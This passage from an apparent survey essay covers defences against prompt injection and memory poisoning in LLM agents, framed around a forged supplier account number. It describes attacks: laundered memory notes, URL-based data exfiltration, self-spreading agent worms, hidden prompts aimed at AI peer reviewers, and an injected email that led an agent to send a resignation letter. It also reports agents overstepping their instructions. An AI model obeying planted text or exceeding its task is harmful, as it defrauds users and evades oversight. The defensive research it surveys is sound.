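Louck supports the design with a formal model of an agent that writes to memory, retrieves from it and acts. The model has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions and requires two independent confirmations. A program called a model checker searches every state the model can reach for a case where an item of untrusted origin leads to a consequential action without the two confirmations or a fresh user approval.

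- A gate that decides from content, or from links recoverable from content, is not safe. The checker finds a short counterexample in which the agent writes an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- Recording the origin at the time of writing is necessary within the model. With this feature off, the checker reaches a state that breaks the rule.
- Recording the origin, together with the rule of two confirmations, is sufficient. None of the model's 3,270 reachable states breaks the rule.

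The first result would hold for a memory of any size, because the argument about identical notes doesn't depend on the number of slots. The second shows that removing one part makes this design fail. That is weaker than the word "necessary" suggests, because a different design might protect the agent in another way.

The third could in principle fail for a larger memory. Louck therefore adds an argument that each step, such as writing or paraphrasing an entry, preserves safety. The checker confirmed this for the small model, and he argues by hand that no step depends on the number of slots or sessions. He acknowledges that the general case still lacks a full machine-checked proof.

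A more important limit is the model's assumption that paraphrasing an entry changes its words and links but never its recorded origin. The proof therefore shows that an agent is safe if its monitor always has the right origin, but not how to build a harness that keeps the origin right through every summary and tool call.

### A benchmark by the author of the defence

Louck also compared his design with other kinds of defence on eight models. The benchmark measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's action, both when the planted text is stored directly and after it has been laundered.

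| Defence | Direct attack | After laundering | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Following links, in the style of *MemLineage* | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Labels within one session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck designed the defence, the benchmark and the simplified versions of the competing systems himself, so the comparison needs some care. The row for CaMeL and FIDES is identical to the row for no defence because his version of them assumes that nobody has tampered with the long-term memory, and so treats everything retrieved from it as clean. The 68% measures what happens when somebody relies on session-level protection for a memory that attackers can reach, not whether an attacker can defeat the labels themselves.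 In Costa and colleagues' formal model, data that a tool writes to storage keeps a label. A harness that preserved those labels between sessions would have a good chance of blocking the same attacks.

The version of *MemLineage* that Louck tested treats an entry as trustworthy whenever its links are inconclusive. He also tried the opposite default on three models. The success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries then fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked, and the gate blocked every legitimate action whose links were inconclusive. This second test is fairer to the idea, and it supports his view that links alone are not enough.

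The 0% for Louck's own design comes from 192 attempts for each kind of attack, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Louck attributes the figure to the structure of the design, not to skilful detection. In this benchmark the monitor always has the correct origin, so a rule that refuses every unconfirmed value of untrusted origin will refuse all the attacks. Somewhat stronger evidence comes from four attacks published by other researchers, which he rebuilt for his benchmark. They succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent and in none of 1,152 attempts against his design.

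The 100% in the last column covers only actions that had their two confirmations. A legitimate payment without them always goes to the user. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist for an ordinary payment, and a small packaging supplier may have only one or none.

### Blocking a payment and judging a number

Even perfect tracing can't distinguish a note based on the supplier's intact website from an identical note based on a tampered page. Louck's gate stops attacks without distinguishing the two. Both notes come from the supplier's website, so the gate treats both as untrusted and blocks the payment. This prevents a fraud if the page was tampered with, but delays a correct payment if it wasn't.

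A complete lineage can justify the block, because one untrusted source is reason enough to stop and check. But a lineage of only trusted sources doesn't show that a block is unnecessary, since one of them may be the accountant who believed the caller from the "bank". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, draws the same distinction between a record of influence, which shows what led to an action, and a record of support, which shows what gives a reason to believe a claim. It points out that a false memory "can cause an action while supporting nothing".

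No label settles whether 4417 belongs to the supplier. That is a question for the supplier or its bank.

### What stays outside the guarantee

Louck's guarantee assumes that the monitor labels each channel correctly. The monitor determines a text's origin from the route it took, never from its content, so an attacker can't forge the origin by writing "confirmed by the bank" on a page. For the same reason, pasted text gets the user's label. If an employee copies a false account number from the website into the chat, that number may support a payment.

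A compromised tool creates a similar problem. If an attacker takes over the company's supplier registry, the monitor will label its false entries as trusted. The rule of two confirmations applies to untrusted values, so it prevents the registry alone from approving a number that came from the web, but it doesn't cover a number that an agent takes straight from the registry, which already counts as trusted. A model could also piece together an account number from several fragments in its context, and Louck leaves tracking such values to future work.

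The gate only controls actions that the agent takes. If the colleague asks the assistant which account the supplier uses, the assistant finds its note and answers 4417. Louck's design shows the origin along with the answer but doesn't block answers. He reports that planted text still biased answers under every defence he tested, including his own. The colleague can then type the number into the bank's website by hand, without any software checking a label.

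## What must be checked before model-written text is used

The company still has to pay its supplier. If the harness blocks every payment that relies on untrusted text, somebody needs a way to lift the block once there is good reason to believe the account number. Raising an integrity label on purpose is called endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information "as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it".

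Endorsement gives a text a less restrictive label than the join rule would, such as T instead of U, without changing the text itself. After endorsement, "Account 4417" has the same digits, but the harness lets the agent do more with them.

Rewriting a text does not make it more trustworthy. *SPA* (2026), a design for labelling the data an agent uses, also enforces this rule, and it requires a separate check before a text can be given a more trusted label.

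### Evidence the author could not choose

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, analyse checked endorsement, in which a program raises a label only if a test succeeds. In one of their examples, a service holds new data under an embargo, and each requester states the time of the request. If the service accepted the stated time without a check, anyone could get the data early by giving a later time. The service can instead endorse the stated time only if its own clock shows that this time has already passed. A requester can still lie by giving an earlier time, but that never releases the data early.

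A check compares a text with some evidence. If the evidence comes from the text itself, an attacker who controls the text can write one that passes. The word "verified" in the assistant's note is worthless for this reason. Calling the phone number on the tampered page is no better, because the attacker may answer. Asking a second model whether the note looks reliable has the same problem if that model receives only the note.

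The correct answer must not leak into the text being checked, either. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a password checker that endorses, or marks as trusted, whatever guess it receives. Faulty code elsewhere in the program could pass it the real password as the guess, letting in an attacker who doesn't know the password. They would allow a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied the value could already read it, as *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) paraphrases their rule.

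They are concerned with secrets, but the same mistake can make a check on an account number unreliable. If the colleague phones the supplier, reads out 4417 and asks whether that is right, a busy clerk may just say yes. A match is much stronger evidence if the clerk reads out the number first.

### What four checks establish

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
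| Recomputing a result | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs are right |
| Comparing with an independent record | Two sources that don't rely on each other agree | Whether both are wrong or out of date |
| Limiting the output to a fixed set | The output is a permitted value | Whether it is the right one |
| Asking a person to confirm the exact action | The person authorized it | Whether the person read it and knew the facts |

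A program can catch a model's arithmetic mistakes by recomputing an invoice's total from its lines. It can also recompute the check digits that many account numbers contain, but a stranger's account number inserted through prompt injection would pass that test because the account is real.

*The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example of a fixed set. An agent has an isolated model sort an untrusted email into one of n categories, endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of its reply. The sender can influence which category appears, which is at most log₂ n bits (three bits for eight categories), but can't put any other words in the subject line. For payments, the set could be a list of 200 approved accounts. If account 4417 is not on the list, the stranger can at most send the money to another approved supplier.

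*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmation to protect an agent's memory. Text from outside stays hidden from the main model until somebody approves it at a gate, which shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. The approval covers that value for one named tool, with no limit on time or purpose. An agent approved to pay 4417 can therefore pay it again for a different invoice. Louck's approvals are stricter, since each is valid for a single payment. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system means provenance and authorization, not factual correctness.

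### Two records, or one page twice

Suppose the company has the supplier's account number in its signed contract and in its payment ledger, and that 1% of the entries in each are wrong. If the errors are independent, both records are wrong with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Relying on one record for the 40,000-euro invoice means an expected loss of 400 euros. Paying only when the two records agree reduces that to about 4 euros at most, because both records would have to be wrong and contain the same wrong number.

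If somebody copied both entries from the supplier's website, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the second record adds nothing. Partial copying does most of the damage too. Let c be the share of entries in the second record that came from the same page as the first. Then

P(both wrong) = c × 0.01 + (1 − c) × 0.0001.

If only a tenth of the entries are copies, the result is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent records.

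Two independent records that are each wrong 1% of the time disagree about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so roughly one invoice in 50 would need a phone call. Copied records never disagree. If a company has compared two records for years without finding a mismatch, its clerks may be very careful, or both records may come from the same source.

The same problem affects votes. Jiang and colleagues let agents share memories, and an entry becomes "community-confirmed" once enough different identities have endorsed it for a given tool. Later users can then rely on it without checking it again. Each identity gets one vote per entry, so an attacker can't vote repeatedly under one name. But if a hundred honest agents all checked 4417 against the same tampered page, their hundred endorsements would provide only as much evidence as one.

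### When a person reads the output

Most often, people use a model's text by reading it. In the Gray Swan competition, some attackers had to make an assistant omit an urgent email about a contract from its summary. Every sentence in such a summary may be true, so a reader sees nothing wrong.

Many assistants cite their sources, and a reader who opens the link can detect a claim that the source doesn't support. But as Wang and colleagues observe, research on attribution usually takes the source itself as given. If the assistant cited the supplier's website for account 4417, the page would support the claim, but the number would still be false.

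Planted text can also slant a summary without a command or a false citation, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls judgment manipulation.

Citations don't reveal omissions, because a summary has no link to an email it left out. Ordinary code in the mail program could list the subject lines of all unread messages beside the summary, taken directly from the mailbox. The reader could then see what the model had to work with, though scanning the list is quick only for twenty messages or so, not two thousand. To check a claim that matters, the reader should look for a source that the summary did not suggest.

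### When another model reads it

Planted text can include an instruction for a model to copy that text into whatever it writes next. If another model reads that output, the text can spread like a computer worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits two 2024 studies with demonstrating this. Morris II used self-copying prompts against AI email assistants, and Prompt Infection passed malicious instructions directly from model to model in a group of agents.

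*AgentWorm* (2026) criticizes Morris II for relying on simplified assistants and strong assumptions about the application. The AgentWorm attack spread over several hops between agents in OpenClaw, one of the agents in which Dash and colleagues tested memory poisoning. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that crosses between agent frameworks without anyone clicking on anything. It travels in files that agents save and later reload. Whether the attack works depends on where the harness inserts the file in the context, and reading files can be more dangerous than writing them.

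Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on a simple product. Suppose each infected agent sends text to n others, and the worm takes hold in each with probability p. The average number of new infections per infected agent is

R = n × p.

If a compromised model sends an injection to 50 other models and it succeeds against 3% of them, it compromises 1.5 more models on average, and the injection spreads. At a 1% success rate, the average is 0.5, and the injection dies out. Making a model more resistant therefore protects the models that receive its output as well as its own users. However, the success rate of a particular injection against particular models can be far above those models' average.

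The receiving harness should treat a message from another agent as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the sender had read. Limiting messages to a fixed set of values is a stronger defence, because a message that can only name one of eight categories, for example, can't carry a copy of a worm. However, this limit also prevents agents from explaining anything to each other.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another problem, which arises when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, delegates work to a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, so the instruction looks fully authorized. The classifier in auto mode therefore examines the task before the handover, while it is still recognizable as the agent's own choice. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions. If they look suspicious, it adds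 a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

### When it triggers an action

OpenAI analyses attacks on ChatGPT in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, such as a web page the assistant reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a developer who can't make every source safe can put a check at the sink.

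Following a link is a sink because the address itself can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker may get a model to request an address containing private details from the conversation, then read them in the website's logs. The user may notice nothing, since loading an image is enough to send the request. Allowing only reputable websites doesn't solve this, because many of them redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people would learn to click through.

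OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages, which a crawler builds without access to any user's conversations. If it is, the agent can open the address automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to find another way, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

Safe Url meets the condition for endorsement well because nothing in the conversation could have influenced the index. A match shows that the address was already public, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI says explicitly that a match doesn't make the page's content trustworthy.

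Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. The security researcher who wrote it reported the underlying flaw to OpenAI in 2023. An agent can still convey information by which public address it chooses to visit, and one choice from 1,000 addresses carries up to about 10 bits. The researcher suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in a session. He also warns that a good check protects only the products that use it, and that OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

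The supplier's invoice involves a different sink, but the company could build the same kind of check. Its harness would look for this exact account number in a record that the supplier's website could not have influenced, regardless of the website's reputation.

### When it serves as a verdict

When people use a model to judge someone's work, the attacker wants a favourable grade. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. The instructions ranged from simple requests for a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. One defence was that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The study rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the manuscript's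 own authors.

It is less clear how much these instructions achieved. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them and found that the model ignored part of it. The model also gave the paper a very high rating without any hidden text, so the instruction had little room to raise it. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarizes controlled studies in which hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses.

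*ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes PhantomLint, a tool that looks for hidden text by comparing the text stored in a file with the text that character recognition finds on the visible page. Any difference points to something a human reader would not see. The method takes a lot of resources at large scale and depends on the quality of the character recognition.

An author can also influence the verdict through visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to manuscripts that agents had written without doing any real experiments. PhantomLint would find nothing in either case. Limiting the reviewer to a score from 1 to 10 would not help, because the score is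 what the author wants to change.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports that Elsevier prohibits AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. A ban works only if reviewers obey it. A more direct way to check a paper's claims is to run its code or repeat its statistics on the original data. That won't show whether the work is original or important, so an editor still needs a person to read it.

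When a model judges another model's actions, the designer can choose what information the judging model receives. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't influence the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the tool results because they could contain planted text.

This protects the classifier but also keeps it from seeing where a value came from. Suppose the colleague asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the assistant calls the payment tool with account 4417. A classifier like this would see the request and the call, but not the page or the note. It might block the payment because the colleague never named an account, but then it would also block a payment to the supplier's real account.

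### When it becomes training data

A developer can also use text from one model to train another. Suppose a model writes a million question-and-answer pairs based on web pages, and an attacker has planted the same false statement on a thousand of those pages. The pairs may repeat it in a thousand different wordings. A filter for commands won't catch the statement because it isn't a command, and a filter for duplicates may miss the paraphrases. A program that counts how many pairs agree will count the one attacker as a thousand independent sources.

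Poisoned text is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. An operator can delete a poisoned note or refuse to act on it, but a finished model's weights have no label for each fact. If the developer has recorded which sources each training pair was derived from, they can at least remove everything derived from the poisoned pages before the next training run.

Jiang and colleagues tested a related case: agents that learn from shared notes without any change to their weights. Communities of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge bases with no human involvement, and a new agent that used one did significantly better on unfamiliar telecom support tasks. None of the direct injections the researchers tried reached the confirmed tier. This is encouraging, but a false statement that looks like useful knowledge is a harder test than an injected command.

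Where possible, the best check is to recompute the result. A program can check arithmetic answers and run tests on generated code regardless of what the model read before writing them. For facts such as account numbers, the developer has to compare the text with independent sources, counting each source once no matter how many sentences repeat its claim.

### Whether people read what they approve

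Many safeguards end by asking a person to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a programming session where one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also offers the automatic alternative to these prompts, which gives it an interest in the result. But its figures on real use are consistent with that result. Users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone proves little, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some things more carefully than others.

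*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

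Better prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file, and the agent then asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

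| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of stating the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 with each of the detailed prompts.

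*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that setting rules in advance did not solve the problem. In this study of 113 people without a software background, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. The simulated agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of them with a participant's approval. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on each action separately.

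An operator can measure how attentive its reviewers are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests that insert a materially wrong proposal among the real ones, block it from taking effect, and record whether the reviewer notices. If reviewers approve proposals as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

A colleague who sees only the prompt "Pay 40,000 euros to account 4417?" has nothing to check. The harness could add that the account number came from a web page and that last year's payments went to a different account. The colleague could then decide using evidence that whoever wrote the page did not control.

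### Monitoring or guarantees

Researchers and developers disagree about where to put most of their effort. Some rely on stronger models and on monitoring what the models do. Others want software outside the model to provide guarantees that hold even when the model is fooled.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) argues for finding attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent and used the successful attacks to improve the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes one such attack, in which a planted email got the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. After the update, the agent recognized the attempt and asked the user what to do. OpenAI considers firm guarantees difficult but expects repeating this process to keep reducing the risk.

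Anthropic reports the strongest results for monitoring. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. It blocked 800 that people had approved and allowed 6 that people stopped. In a commissioned evaluation of 72 injection scenarios, each attempted ten times, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attackers had developed their texts against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

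Supporters of monitoring can also point out that guarantees often depend on a person. Jiang and colleagues prove that outside text can reach a sensitive action through memory only if somebody confirms the action. If that person catches 13.6% of bad requests, most are still approved, even though the theorem holds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that every commercially used method of reducing confirmation prompts either lets the agent do more without asking or depends on a correctly configured sandbox.

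The case for guarantees rests on the attacker's ability to adapt. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes content inspection as an arms race in which attackers respond to every detector by finding a new way around it. Anthropic's results don't rule this out. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that this is not the rate for ordinary use. But an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of succeeding than the miss rate for a single attempt. Anthropic also reports that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

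A list of approved accounts has no comparable miss rate, because no wording on a web page can add an account to it. The Decoder argues that using agents for tasks such as banking is hard to justify until someone fixes the technical flaw. It rejects OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams against people, arguing that people can learn to be careful, whereas this weakness is built into the models.

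Agents with security guarantees may also be getting better at completing tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* tests an agent with label checks always on. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent completed about as many as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It achieves this by having the planning model decide which data to endorse before that model sees any outside text. An attacker therefore can't influence the decision, but a bad decision can still let a false value through.

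In practice, each side also uses the other's methods. Anthropic protects its classifier with a fixed rule, enforced by ordinary software, that withholds tool results from it. Safe Url is also a fixed rule outside the model, though the company behind it puts much of its effort into training. The better choice depends largely on whether the permitted actions can be listed in advance. A company with 200 suppliers can list their accounts, so a fixed rule can work there. Nobody can list every permitted action for a programming agent that runs hundreds of different commands a day, and a classifier is probably better than a tired person at judging those commands.

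For the supplier's invoice, a line of ordinary code can compare account 4417 with the number in last year's ledger. If they differ, the colleague can call the supplier on the phone number in the contract.
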